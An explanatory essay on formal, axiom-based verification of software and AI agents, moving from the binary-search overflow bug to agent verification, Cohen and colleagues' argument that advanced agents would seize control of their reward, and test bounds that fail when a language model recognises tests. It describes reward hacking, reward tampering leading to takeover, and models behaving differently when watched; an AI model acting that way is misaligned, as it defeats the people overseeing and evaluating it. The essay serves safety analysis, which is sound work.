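# Axiomatic reasoning about AI behaviour: choosing assumptions, checking them against the system, and proving what follows

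## What the method is, shown on a small program

Axiomatic reasoning uses proof, in addition to testing, to establish how a system will behave. An engineer writes down assumptions about the system and its surroundings, checks that the real system satisfies them, and proves from them that it will behave as intended. If the check or the proof fails, the engineer changes the assumptions or the design and starts again. Computer scientists have used this approach, called formal methods, on conventional hardware and software for decades. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) describe it as routine in integrated circuit design and ask what it would take to do the same for AI systems, whose behaviour often comes from training on data.

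Even a simple program that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, about eighteen billion billion, which is too many to test. A proof can cover every pair, as long as its assumptions are true.

### A conditional guarantee

An axiom here is a statement about a system or its surroundings that a proof takes as a premise. These axioms can be false, though school geometry may have taught readers to think of axioms as self-evident, and much of the work is finding out whether they are true. The property is the behaviour to be proved, stated precisely enough to be true or false of the system. "The car drives safely" is too vague, but "The car stays at least two metres from every other object while it moves" is precise enough.

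Axioms and properties can look alike because both are statements about the world. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, whose definitions appear in the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, distinguish them by grammatical mood. A domain assumption is in the indicative mood because it describes the environment as it is, whatever the machine does. A requirement is in the optative mood, which expresses wishes, because it describes the environment as the customer would like the machine to make it.

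A formal model is a mathematical description of a system in which the axioms hold by definition. Proofs are about formal models, and a short piece of logic carries their results over to real things:

1. In every system where the axioms are true, the property is true.
2. The axioms are true of this real system.
3. So this real system has the property.

Verification means establishing line 1. Validation means establishing line 2 and checking that the property is the one people want. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) expresses the same division as two questions, "Did I build the system right?" and "Did I build the right system?" It gives the form of a verification theorem as "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." When φ is false, nothing follows about ψ, and the system may still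 behave well through luck or for a reason the proof left out. More usefully, if the system violates ψ and the proof contains no mistake, then at least one axiom is false.

People often rely on axioms they never wrote down. GreaterWrong's *Axiom*, a short wiki entry, gives the example of a formal model of how videos spread online, in which people are points, friendships are lines between them, and each line has a probability that one friend tells the other. Anyone who uses this model to predict a video's reach assumes, among other things, that videos spread only between friends.

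### Choosing, checking, proving, revising

The method is a loop of four steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Choose | Knowledge of the system and its surroundings; a rough idea of the behaviour wanted | A list of axioms and a precise property |
| Check | The axioms and the real system | For each axiom, evidence that it holds or an observation that it does not |
| Prove | The axioms and the property | A proof, a counterexample, or no answer in the time available |
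| Revise | A failed check, a counterexample or a stalled proof | New axioms, a new design or a weaker property, and another round |

A counterexample is a case that the axioms allow but in which the property fails. Software can do much of the proving. Seshia and colleagues describe the usual tool as taking formal models of the system and its environment, along with the property, and returning yes or no. A "no" typically comes with an error trace, a run of the system in which the property fails. The environment depends on the task, and *Trustworthy AI* (2020) suggests that for code that operates a printer or a disk, it might be the operating system.

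A revision can add an assumption instead of repairing the design. OpenJML, a verifier for Java programs, rejects a function that returns the absolute value of a number. The most negative 32-bit integer is −2,147,483,648 and the largest positive one is 2,147,483,647, so one input has no positive counterpart. If the programmer adds the assumption that this input never occurs, the proof succeeds with the function unchanged. Whoever calls the function must then make sure that the assumption is true.

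### Binary search

Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by halving. The program compares the value it is looking for, the key, with the middle entry. If the key is larger, the lower half drops out; if it is smaller, the upper half does; and the program repeats this on what is left. A list of a billion entries takes about thirty comparisons. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, prints the version he wrote for Java's standard library, which in slightly simplified form reads:

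```
low = 0
high = length - 1
while low <= high:
    mid = (low + high) / 2          (rounded down)
    if a[mid] < key:         low = mid + 1
    else if a[mid] > key:    high = mid - 1
    else:                    return mid
return "not found"
```

The property is that, on a sorted array `a`, the program stops, never reads outside the array, and returns a position of the key if the key is there and "not found" if it isn't.

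The proof relies on a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop begins and remains true after each pass. Meyer proves a closely related program correct in *Getting a program right, in nine episodes* and compares the technique to mathematical induction. Here the invariant is that every entry before position `low` is smaller than the key and every entry after position `high` is larger.

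- At the start there are no entries before position 0 or after the last position, so the invariant holds trivially.
- On each pass `mid` lies between `low` and `high`, so the program reads inside the array. If the entry there is smaller than the key, then, because the array is sorted, so is everything before it, and `low` can move to `mid + 1` without breaking the invariant. The opposite case is the mirror image.
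- Each pass that does not find the key shortens the stretch from `low` to `high`, so the loop has to stop. If it stops because `low` has passed `high`, every position is before `low` or after `high`, and the key is nowhere in the array.

The proof depends on the claim that `mid` lies between `low` and `high`. Since low ≤ high, the sum low + high is at least 2 × low and at most 2 × high, so half the sum, rounded down, is still between low and high. This argument is correct for mathematical integers, which have no upper limit. The proof therefore needs the axiom that the machine's addition always gives the mathematical sum, however large.

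That axiom is false for Java's 32-bit integers. Suppose the program is searching a very large array between low = 1,500,000,000 and high = 1,600,000,000. The sum should be 3,100,000,000, which exceeds the maximum of 2,147,483,647. Java wraps around, in effect subtracting 2³², and gets −1,194,967,296. Half of that is −597,483,648, whereas the correct midpoint is 1,550,000,000. Arrays have no negative positions, so the program crashes.

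The proof is still valid for a machine with unbounded integers. Jon Bentley had published such a proof in his book *Programming Pearls*, and tested the program too, yet the flaw went unnoticed for two decades. It was in Java's library for about nine years before it broke somebody's program. According to Bloch, it can occur in arrays of about a billion entries or more, a size that was inconceivable when Bentley wrote. The axiom was always false, but this did no harm for years, until computers got bigger. Bentley had acknowledged this limit, and Meyer quotes his remark that the proof was "unfinished by some standards" because it left open errors such as word overflow, which is the error here.

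Bloch's repair is to compute the midpoint another way:

```
mid = low + (high - low) / 2
```

With the same numbers, high − low is 100,000,000, half of that is 50,000,000, and the midpoint is 1,550,000,000. The new proof needs a much weaker axiom: whenever the exact result of an operation fits into 32 bits, the machine returns that result. But the proof must now also show that every intermediate result fits. They all do because 0 ≤ low ≤ high, so the difference is no larger than `high` and the midpoint lies between `low` and `high`.

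The condition that `low` is not negative is easy to overlook. Meyer writes that the repaired expression will not overflow if both ends are within range. This is not quite true for languages that let a programmer number array positions from any starting point, which he also has in mind. Positions −2,000,000,000 and 2,000,000,000 are both within range, but they differ by four billion, which is not. Other axioms remain: the array is sorted, no other program changes it during the search, and the compiler and the chip follow the language definition.

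Automatic tools catch the flaw only if somebody supplies the right axiom. The Viper Project's *Overflow Checking* applies a verifier called Gobra to a binary search written in Go. By default, Gobra does not check for overflow. With the check switched on, it flags the midpoint line, and after the repair it reports no errors. Verification fails again if the user makes the array longer than a 32-bit integer can count and has Gobra treat integers as 32 bits wide, but the same program passes with 64-bit integers.

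Bloch had to revise his own first fix for C and C++, which rested on a false assumption about what happens when a sum of signed integers overflows. He corrected it in 2008, after Antoine Trux of Nokia Research pointed out that the C standard leaves the result undefined. Bloch concludes that it is "not sufficient merely to prove a program correct", and that one has to test it too. In the terms used here, testing is one way to check axioms, including those that nobody thought to write down.

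### Hoare's choice of axioms for overflow

In *How can we reason about software?*, Leroy (2021) traces proofs about programs to three articles, by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and C. A. R. Hoare in 1969. Hoare's article, *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, gave the approach its name and introduced the notation P{Q}R, which means that if P is true before program Q runs, R will be true when it finishes. For binary search, P would be "the array is sorted" and R would be the statement about what the program returns.

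Hoare begins with arithmetic. He lists nine axioms, such as x + y = y + x, and observes that they hold for both the infinite integers of mathematics and the non-negative integers inside a computer, largely regardless of how the computer handles overflow. A further axiom is needed to specify what happens when a result would exceed the largest number, max, and he offers three mutually exclusive ones. The last column of the table below shows how each affects the faulty midpoint line, for a key that occurs only in the stretch from 1,500,000,000 to 1,600,000,000.

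| Axiom | 2 + 3 on a machine that has only 0, 1, 2 and 3 | The old midpoint line on a 32-bit machine |
|---|---|---|
| Strict interpretation: max + 1 does not exist | No result; the program never completes the operation | The search ends without an answer |
| Firm boundary: max + 1 = max | 3 | `mid` is 1,073,741,823, below `low`; the search goes back there on every pass and never ends |
| Modulo arithmetic: max + 1 = 0 | 1 | In Java's version, which wraps to the most negative number, `mid` is −597,483,648 and the program crashes |

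Each of the three is consistent, and a programmer can prove theorems from any of them, but deduction cannot settle which one is true of a given computer. Hoare says explicitly that a theorem proved this way need not hold unless the program runs on an implementation that satisfies the chosen axiom. He advises listing any such machine-dependent axiom among the conditions for using the program. People who move the program to another computer then know what to check, and if that computer doesn't satisfy the axiom, the proof shows them which parts of the program need changing.

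Bloch's article offers a second repair for Java, `(low + high) >>> 1`. The sum wraps to −1,194,967,296, but `>>>` treats the same bits as the unsigned number 3,100,000,000 and halves it to the correct midpoint, 1,550,000,000. This repair depends on modulo arithmetic, so it would give the wrong midpoint on a firm-boundary machine, whereas `low + (high − low)/2` would still work because it never overflows.

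Users still make this choice today. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University documents how GCC, a widely used C compiler, treats signed integers. One setting makes them wrap on overflow, another makes the program halt, and with neither the compiler may generate code on the assumption that overflow never happens. Proof tools offer similar choices. The KeY Project's prover for Java has three settings for integers, and the default treats them as unbounded, although the project acknowledges in its documentation that this "does not fulfil the correctness criteria". A user who keeps the default relies on the same axiom that failed in Bentley's proof.

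Hoare's guarantee, P{Q}R, is also conditional on Q finishing, and it does not establish that Q will finish. His example program divides x by y through repeated subtraction, and he proves that at the end x = r + y × q, with the remainder r smaller than y. If y is zero, the program subtracts zero forever. The theorem is still true, because it only concerns runs that end. It does not prove that the program always completes the division, and checking the integer arithmetic would not reveal that someone had misread it that way.

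### Agents and rewards

In AI the system is often an agent, which Russell and colleagues define as a system that perceives and acts in some environment. The environment is whatever lies outside the agent, supplies its observations and changes with its actions. A policy is the agent's rule for picking an action in each situation. A reward function scores outcomes, and designers build or train the agent to maximize the expected total score. An expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a robot vacuum earns one point per gram of dirt it picks up. A room with an 80% chance of holding 100 grams, and otherwise none, has an expected value of 80 points, so the robot should prefer it to a room that certainly holds 70 grams.

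Agents make both halves of validation harder. Russell and colleagues note that the correctness of ordinary software is relative to a fixed and known machine, while designers of AI systems know the environment only in part. The description of the chip left out overflow, but it could at least be checked against the chip's manual.

The property can also be wrong. In an example that Russell and colleagues take from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, the robot vacuum cleaner has the task of cleaning up as much dirt as possible, and it can also empty its container. If there are 50 grams of dirt on the floor, cleaning once earns 50 points, but cleaning up the same dirt ten times, dumping it back each time in between, earns 500. A proof that the robot maximises its expected reward could be valid, with every axiom true of the robot and the room, even though the robot keeps dumping dirt back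 on the floor. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is. Russell and colleagues add that no further proof can straightforwardly close this gap, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no formal definitions of their own to compare the requirement with.

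## Choosing the axioms

Bentley needed axioms about one kind of machine, but a proof about a robot vacuum cleaner needs axioms about much more. It helps to sort these axioms by subject, because each subject requires a different kind of evidence later.

| Subject | An axiom about a robot vacuum cleaner | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The program always picks the action with the highest expected reward | A programmer cut the calculation short to save battery |
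| Training | The training rooms had the same mix of floors as customers' homes | None of the training rooms had a thick carpet |
| Environment | The floor has no stairs | The customer lives in a house with stairs |
| People | Nobody moves the furniture while the robot works | A child pushes a chair |
| Hardware | The dirt sensor is accurate to within a gram | Dust covers the sensor |

Axioms can describe a system or prescribe what it should be like. "The floor has no stairs" describes a home. "The wheels never turn faster than twice a second" could describe a finished robot, but it could also instruct the robot's builder, who can make the axiom true by fitting a limiter. Koen Holtman's constraints on an agent whose reward function people can change are instructions of this kind. The axioms of expected utility have been used both to describe how an agent chooses and to set a standard for how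 it should choose. Later sections discuss both sets of axioms.

Designers can guarantee that an axiom holds only if they control what it describes. *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (Carlson, 2019) proposes eleven axioms for making artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can do) safe. Nearly all of them are instructions, such as storing the system's ethics on a blockchain (a shared record that no single party can alter) and giving developers access to AGI technology only through a licence. A programmer can carry out the storage instruction but can't ensure that every developer in the world has a licence. A proof that uses the licensing axiom as a premise therefore depends on a doubtful prediction about people.

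### Strong axioms and weak ones

One axiom is stronger than another if it implies the other but not the reverse. "Other objects stand still" is stronger than "other objects move at no more than 5 metres per second". Anything that follows from the speed limit also follows from standing still, so the stronger axiom makes proofs easier, but it is true in fewer situations.

The property from the last section is that a car stays at least two metres from every other object while it moves. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second when an object appears straight ahead, at the limit of the sensors' range. The brakes act after half a second, and then slow the car by 5 metres per second every second. The car covers 5 metres before braking and 10 metres while braking, and stops 2.5 seconds after the object appears. The sensor range needed to keep the two-metre distance depends on the axiom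 about the object.

| Axiom | Sensor range that the proof needs | Where the axiom holds |
|---|---|---|
| Other objects stand still | 15 + 2 = 17 metres | A car park with nobody in it |
| Other objects move at 5 metres per second or less | 15 + 12.5 + 2 = 29.5 metres | A street with walkers and joggers but no cyclists |
| Other objects move at any speed | No range is enough | Everywhere |

A cautious way to choose axioms is to start with the weakest ones that clearly hold in the world, derive what follows, test the result, and strengthen the axioms only as much as the next theorem requires. The early theorems will be weak, because such axioms also hold in many worlds unlike ours. Computer science offers some encouragement. A few abstract models of computation describe very well what real machines can calculate, and the running times theorists derive from them apply to real machines with small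 adjustments.

People often don't notice that they have started with a strong axiom, because it can look like a harmless simplification. For example, a proof that a certain training process yields a safe system might use differential equations that treat training as a smooth flow. Real training moves in steps of finite size, so where the smooth path bends left, a step can overshoot to the right, towards a system that the theorem doesn't cover. The fault here is in the choice of axiom rather than in theorems generally, but such a fault can go unnoticed even when the program is only a few lines long, as it did in Bentley's proof.

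An idealised axiom may still be useful. A proof that assumes Newtonian physics gives some evidence about a machine in our quantum world, and the strength of that evidence depends on how much the argument relies on the difference between the two. One can roughly measure a proof's usefulness by comparing confidence in the axioms with confidence in the property before the proof. If an engineer is 60% sure that a robot is safe and 95% sure that all the axioms hold, a valid proof should make her at least 95% sure that it is safe. If she is only 60% sure that all the axioms hold, the proof adds very little.

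It is not always obvious which of two assumptions is stronger. Selection theorems have roughly this form: if some process, such as training or natural selection, keeps only the agents that do well across a certain class of environments, then the surviving agents will have a certain feature. Suppose the feature is a memory of places already visited. If the class contains only rooms that a robot can take in at a glance, robots without memory do just as well and the theorem is false. If the class also contains mazes of every shape, robots without memory do worse and the proof works. Widening the class makes the assumption stronger, even though it sounds more general, because the theorem then applies only to robots that faced all those mazes, and not to one trained in ten living rooms. So the class should be as small as the proof allows.

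Claims about AGI can also hide their content in a premise. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026, preprint) examines the idea of a system that can solve any problem. If "any" is unrestricted, the problems include some that no program can solve, such as deciding for every program whether it will ever stop. If the class is narrowed until success becomes possible, Majumdar writes, "the restriction itself carries all the substantive content". The list of tasks is therefore the useful part of such a claim to examine. Majumdar also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can mean a system no longer counts as general, which would make any axiom about that mix fragile.

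### Two tests before any proof

Hoare offered his three overflow axioms as alternatives, and adopting any two of them together leads to a contradiction. For example, on a machine that has only the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3, the firm-boundary axiom gives 3 + 1 = 3 and the modulo axiom gives 3 + 1 = 0, so together they prove that 3 = 0.

A contradiction in the axioms is worse than one wrong sum, because it lets us prove any claim. Suppose the axioms imply both that 3 = 0 and that 3 and 0 are different numbers. Let Q be any claim, such as "the robot never falls downstairs". Since 3 = 0, the statement "3 = 0 or Q" is true. But 3 and 0 are different numbers, so Q must be true. The same steps prove that the robot does fall downstairs, so we learn nothing about the robot from either proof, even though both are valid.

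One can test for this fault by looking for a case, real or imagined, in which all the axioms hold, since inconsistent axioms have no such case. The choice of case matters, as some aviation rules show. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) turned a few British rules of the air into logical formulas for a program that flies an unmanned aircraft. When two aircraft approach head-on and might collide, each must turn right. Near an aerodrome, an aircraft must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise.

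An aircraft cruising alone over open country satisfies both rules, so the rules are consistent. But suppose we add the axiom that, at some moment, another aircraft approaches head-on while ours is turning near an aerodrome and has had no instructions. The formulas then require the program both to believe that it is heading right and not to believe it. From this contradiction one can prove that the two aircraft never collide, and also that they always do. A consistency check for a theorem about collisions therefore needs a case in which a collision threatens. Fisher and colleagues remark that verification can bring out inconsistencies in the rules, which is a useful by-product.

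The other test is for circularity, where an axiom already contains the conclusion. Carlson wants to ensure that an AGI's values match human ones, and one of the eleven axioms is that its control structure has "human-compatible values" at the root. Anybody who grants that has granted most of what Carlson set out to show, and the ledgers and licences have little left to do. (Carlson offers the axioms as a step towards a formal proof, if one is possible, and does not claim to have one.)

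The axioms of any valid proof together imply its conclusion, so in some sense they contain it. The problem with Carlson's axiom is that it implies the conclusion almost by itself and is no easier to check. A useful test is whether someone who doubts the property could still accept the axiom. Someone can doubt that binary search works and still agree that the list is sorted, but it's hard to see how anyone who doubts that an AGI will have human-compatible values could accept Carlson's axiom.

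### Where the system ends

The axioms also depend on what one counts as part of the system. Fisher and colleagues study machines in which ordinary control software steers the wheels or thrusters, while a separate program, the agent, makes the high-level choices from an explicit list of beliefs, goals and plans. They count only the agent as the system, and verify its choices but not their effects on the world.

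In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) replace the usual safety property with one about the agent's beliefs. The usual property is □¬bad, where □ means "at every moment", so nothing bad ever happens. Theirs is □B¬bad, where B means "the agent believes", so the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. They describe this as the agent never believing that something bad happens, which is slightly weaker than the formula. An agent with no opinion never believes that something bad is happening, but it doesn't believe that nothing bad is happening either.

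The 2013 article gives two reasons for the narrower target. Nobody has an exact formal model of the real world, so nobody can be certain what an action will do. People also judge one another in much the same way, by whether someone made the safest choice given the information available. The approach distinguishes a robot that causes harm because of a mistaken belief from one that knew of the danger and went ahead.

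A rescue robot shows what the narrow boundary leaves for later. It searches a grid of nine squares for a person under rubble, and it can detect the person only from the same square. With no axioms about the world beyond a list of what the sensors might report, Dennis and colleagues verified that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe it has been in every square. That is a fact about the robot's program. To prove that the robot will find the person, they add three axioms:

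- The robot believes it sees a person exactly when the two are in the same square.
- The robot believes it is in a square exactly when it is there.
- The person stays in one square.

Suppose the robot never believes it sees a person. Then it eventually believes it has been in all nine squares, and since its beliefs about its position are correct, it has been in all nine. One of them is the person's square, and while the robot was there, its correct sensors would have made it believe it saw a person, which contradicts the supposition. So at some moment the robot believes it sees a person, and because its sensors are correct, it is in the person's square at that moment.

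Dennis and colleagues stress that the proof needs the axiom that the person stays put. Without it, a dazed survivor could wander into a square that the robot has just left. The shorter 2013 article mentions only accurate sensors and working motors, and concludes that the robot will either find the person or the area is really empty. Taken literally, that conclusion does not follow from those two assumptions. Readers can easily miss such a small omission in prose, but a formal proof could not have gone through without the missing axiom.

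Fisher and colleagues consider a satellite that has to keep to a path. To prove that the satellite always believes it is on its path, they would have to assume that nothing ever knocks it off, which is plainly false and which they call "an impossibly strong assumption about the environment". They instead prove that if the satellite notices it has left the path, it will form the intention to return. Whether it notices depends on its sensors, which somebody else has to assess. When they also allow for thrusters that nobody can repair, they weaken the property further, to say that eventually the satellite either always believes it is on its path or has told ground control about a problem.

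An agent that never believes anything is unsafe will never choose an action it believes to be unsafe, so it would pass that test even if it drove into a wall. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that someone must also analyse how accurate the agent's beliefs are, and that they have not done so. Their method also requires a program whose beliefs can be read from a list, so they distinguish such programs from systems controlled by neural networks, where the reasons for an action are often opaque.

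### An argument with its assumptions listed

Arguments about advanced AI rarely list their axioms, but one well-known argument does. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an agent that has to learn its goal from the rewards it receives. People send it a large reward when something about the world pleases them, and it has to work out what that was. It may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them, and no observation can refute this.

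Suppose the robot vacuum reads its points from a memory cell. It could hypothesise that it gets points for clean floors, or that it gets them for a high number in the cell. Both hypotheses predict the same points as long as the cell records the cleaning correctly. The robot can test which is right by writing a high number into the cell while the floor is still dirty. The clean-floor hypothesis then wrongly predicts no points. The memory-cell hypothesis cannot fail such a test, because the robot learns of its points only by reading the cell.

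Cohen restates the six assumptions in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, and gives his own guess at how likely each is to fail. His estimates are for agents whose builders don't try to avoid the assumptions, and he deliberately erred on the side of optimism.

| Assumption | Cohen's odds that it fails | What would make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about its environment | 10% that it fails for 5% of agents or more | An agent that never considers where reward comes from |
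| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on the result | 40% that it fails for 40% or more | Training that keeps the agent close to imitating people |
| It has no large built-in bias against the hypothesis that its goal is the reward signal itself | 25% that it fails for 35% or more | An agent that has only ever known a chessboard |
| An experiment to tell the two hypotheses apart is cheap, whichever is true | 30% that it fails for 30% or more | An agent that cares only about the near future, so that any detour is costly |
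| If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough options can probably manage it | 15% that it fails for 10% or more | Shutting the agent and its operator in a sealed room together |
| It can probably beat a weaker player at any game that it is possible to win | 5% that it fails for 1% or more | No agent ever becomes that capable |

From these assumptions the authors conclude that the agent will interfere with its own reward, and that this will end very badly for people. Their article for The Conversation, reprinted in Startup Daily, gives the example of an agent whose reward depends on a number that a camera sees. However secure the camera is, the agent could use a little more energy to protect it a little better from asteroids, cosmic rays or people. The agent therefore competes with humanity for all the available energy and, by the assumption about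 games, wins.

The assumptions seem to pass the consistency test, since one can imagine an agent that satisfies them all. It is less clear that they avoid circularity. In the essay, Cohen takes "sufficiently advanced" to mean capable of taking over the world if it wanted to. That makes the assumption about winning true almost by definition, as he more or less acknowledges, and the open question is whether anybody will ever build such an agent.

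The assumptions also contain words like "likely" and "probably", so the conclusion can only be probable too. If each of six assumptions has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If they are not independent, the chance could be as low as 40%.

Critics have objected most sharply to the assumption about hypotheses. Cohen reports their objection that an advanced agent won't form hypotheses about the origin of reward because it won't be trying to maximise reward. Training with rewards shapes what an agent does, but it need not make the agent want reward. The critics' main example is people, most of whom don't spend their lives pursuing dopamine, even though it is often described as the brain's reward signal.

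Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, the agent has to treat reward as evidence of success, find out what causes the reward, and do that. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, he argues more generally that agents that cannot test several models of what leads to reward will fail at some tasks. He also thinks that once an agent has learned to pursue reward in new games, it will find that the strategy works elsewhere. As for people, he says reward learning is only one source of human goals. Sexual attraction, for example, comes before any experience that could have rewarded it. This only partly answers the critics, whose account of the brain includes reward circuits present from birth.

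A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of the essay accepts the assumption about hypotheses but objects that an agent can form such a hypothesis without acting on it. For example, a monk may correctly suppose that narcotics would feel better than any meditation and still refuse them because he knows they would change what he cares about.

I think this means the list is missing a premise, which is that the agent chooses its actions by how much reward it expects from them. For an agent designed to work that way, the premise is true by construction and the monk example is irrelevant. For a trained model, it is an axiom about what training produces. The video games show that a very capable agent must be able to pursue reward when a task demands it, but not that it will do so when it could simply clean the floor, which is the point in dispute.

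Listing the assumptions is useful even to readers who reject the conclusion, because a designer could escape the argument by building an agent that violates any one of them. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* quotes Cohen asking whether researchers can design advanced agents that avoid the assumptions.

### Assumptions that usually go unstated

The missing premise in that argument is specific to it. Others are so common in science and engineering that people hardly notice making them. Conjecture's *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* collects six that may fail for AI systems much more powerful than today's. (Conjecture is an AI safety company, and alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people want.)

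One assumption is that the quantities in a problem have limits that somebody can estimate. Bentley's proof needed a limit on the length of arrays, which nobody enforced. Cryptographers state their limits openly, and most of their guarantees assume an attacker whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Nobody knows of a limit, short of the laws of physics, on how far a very capable AI system could reshape the world. Conjecture accepts a proof if it needs no limit, if somebody has shown that its limit is real, or if the designers enforce that limit. It doesn't accept a limit assumed only to make the proof work.

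Three more concern how a system behaves. People assume that they can study it apart from the world around it, but attackers have extracted secrets from chips by measuring their power consumption, which formal models of encryption usually leave out. They assume that an average over what a system might do now is a good predictor of what it will do later. But a robot vacuum rewarded for collecting dirt will hardly ever dump its dirt and clean it up again if it moves at random, and will do so almost constantly if it is good at maximising its reward. They also assume that an intervention has its obvious effect. But a cancer can adapt to drugs that block some of its signalling pathways by using the others, and a robot that loses points for dumping dirt in the kitchen may start dumping it in the hall.

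The remaining two assumptions are that researchers can experiment on the system itself and that they can try again after a failure. Both are about the method more than the machine. Without access to the system, researchers can't check an axiom against it directly, and they can't revise the design if the first failure is a catastrophe.

Conjecture expects all six to fail by default for advanced AI, but most of them are reasonable for the rescue robot on its grid. In the dispute about reward, someone who rejects Cohen's conclusion because they think interfering with the reward will always be too difficult is also assuming a limit on what the agent can do. They need the same evidence for that limit as someone who uses one to prove that an agent is safe.

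## Checking that the axioms hold of the real system

Different axioms about the robot vacuum need different evidence. An engineer can make the axiom about wheel speed true by fitting a limiter. She can test the dirt sensor on known weights of dirt, and she can search for rooms where the program picks a bad action. But she can't find out at the factory whether a child will later push a chair, so the best she can do for that axiom is make the robot detect when it happens.

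### Making an axiom true, and inspecting the result

An axiom is true by construction if the designer built the system so that it must hold. This can be easy to do. For example, the binary search program can make Bentley's axiom about overflow true by first rejecting any array with more than 2³⁰ entries, about 1.07 billion. The last position is then at most 2³⁰ − 1, so low + high is at most 2³¹ − 2, one less than the largest signed 32-bit integer. The old midpoint line now always works, and Bentley's proof applies to the real machine. However, the program rejects some arrays that Bloch's repaired version would search.

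Designing a system to make an axiom true replaces that axiom with others that are easier to check. If a robot's design includes a limiter on wheel speed, the axiom about that speed follows from two others, that the limiter works and that the factory fitted it. An inspector can test a limiter on a bench, then open the robot to see whether it has one. For software, the inspector can compare the program that runs with the program in the proof. A proof about a C program may need integers to wrap on overflow. GCC has a setting that makes them wrap, but it helps only if it was on when the program was last compiled, which the inspector can check in the build records.

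Inspection matters because the finished system can differ from the design. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation the month before were not isolated from one another, though they were supposed to be. Design documents only record what the designers intended, so checking an axiom about isolation requires trying to break the isolation in the running system.

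### Measuring an axiom on samples

Many axioms are about things that no designer fully controls, such as how a sensor responds to real dirt. Suppose the engineer weighs out dirt 3,000 times, and the sensor's reading is within a gram of the weighed amount every time. The sensor could still be wrong occasionally, but a short calculation gives an upper bound on how often.

Let p be the proportion of uses in which the axiom fails. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineer looks for the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

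```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n          (because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small)
```

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on its failure rate. For 3,000 trials, the bound is 0.1%. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than 5% of such test series would contain no failures.

Tests that bound a sensor's error rate at 0.1% are weak support for a proof that assumes the sensor is always accurate. At that error rate, a robot that reads its sensor 1,000 times a day would have no errors on only 37% of days. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million clean trials. A single failure, however, refutes the premise as written. The engineer then has to weaken it, perhaps to accuracy within two grams, and check whether the proof still works.

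A proof also guarantees its conclusion only if all its axioms are true, so small doubts accumulate, as they did for Cohen's six assumptions. If the engineer is 99% confident in each of twenty axioms and they are statistically independent, the chance that all are true is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Even without independence, it is at least 80%, because the chance that at least one is false can't exceed 20 × 1%. To be 99% confident in the whole list without assuming independence, she needs 99.95% confidence in each axiom. These figures don't account for any axiom she relied on without writing it down.

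The 3/n rule requires the trials to be independent. If pet hair confuses the sensor, 3,000 weighings from one bag of sand amount to little more than a single trial. The trials must also resemble later use, so a clean record on bare floors gives no bound for homes with thick carpets. Conditions can also change after testing ends, as they did for binary search when arrays grew.

A system's average failure rate is almost irrelevant when an adversary chooses the inputs. Suppose a system fails on 0.1% of the inputs that ordinary users send. An attacker who tries inputs at random will need about a thousand attempts to find one that causes a failure, and can then use it every time.

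A language model is harder to check than a dirt sensor because it may be able to tell a test from real use. The text of a test may contain signs that it is one, such as an implausible story or a company that doesn't exist. If the model has learned to behave differently when those signs are present, trials without a violation are little evidence about how it behaves outside tests.

In a bad case, a trained model never violates the axiom when it recognises a test, and behaves as it would in real use when it doesn't. Only the unrecognised tests then give evidence about real use. If the model recognises a share r of the n tests, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(n(1 − r)).

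| Share of tests the model recognises | Informative trials out of 3,000 | 95% upper bound on violations in real use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 300 | 1% |
| 99% | 30 | About 10% |
| All | 0 | No bound |

In the last row, the model could violate the axiom on every real occasion and still pass any number of tests of this kind.

The engineer needs to know r to use the corrected formula, but r is hard to measure. She could show the model a mixture of tests and real conversations and ask it which are which, or look for remarks about testing in its written reasoning. But a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, so a count of such remarks can be too low. The count can also be too high for this purpose, since a model may recognise a test and behave no differently. The engineer needs to establish that recognition makes no difference to behaviour, which is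 another axiom about the trained model. She could also draw test cases from real use, which would give the model less to recognise.

### Searching for violations

Random sampling is a slow way to find rare failures. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) ran a million random programs through several versions of two widely used compilers. One of these, LLVM 2.8, translated about two programs in a million into incorrect machine code. Someone who tried only 3,000 of those programs would have had less than a 1% chance of finding a failure.

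A search concentrates on cases where failure is likely. Csmith, the tool behind that experiment, generates random C programs that combine features of the language in unusual ways. The researchers compile each program with several compilers, run the results and compare the outputs, so they don't need to know the correct output in advance. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and a majority vote suggests which.

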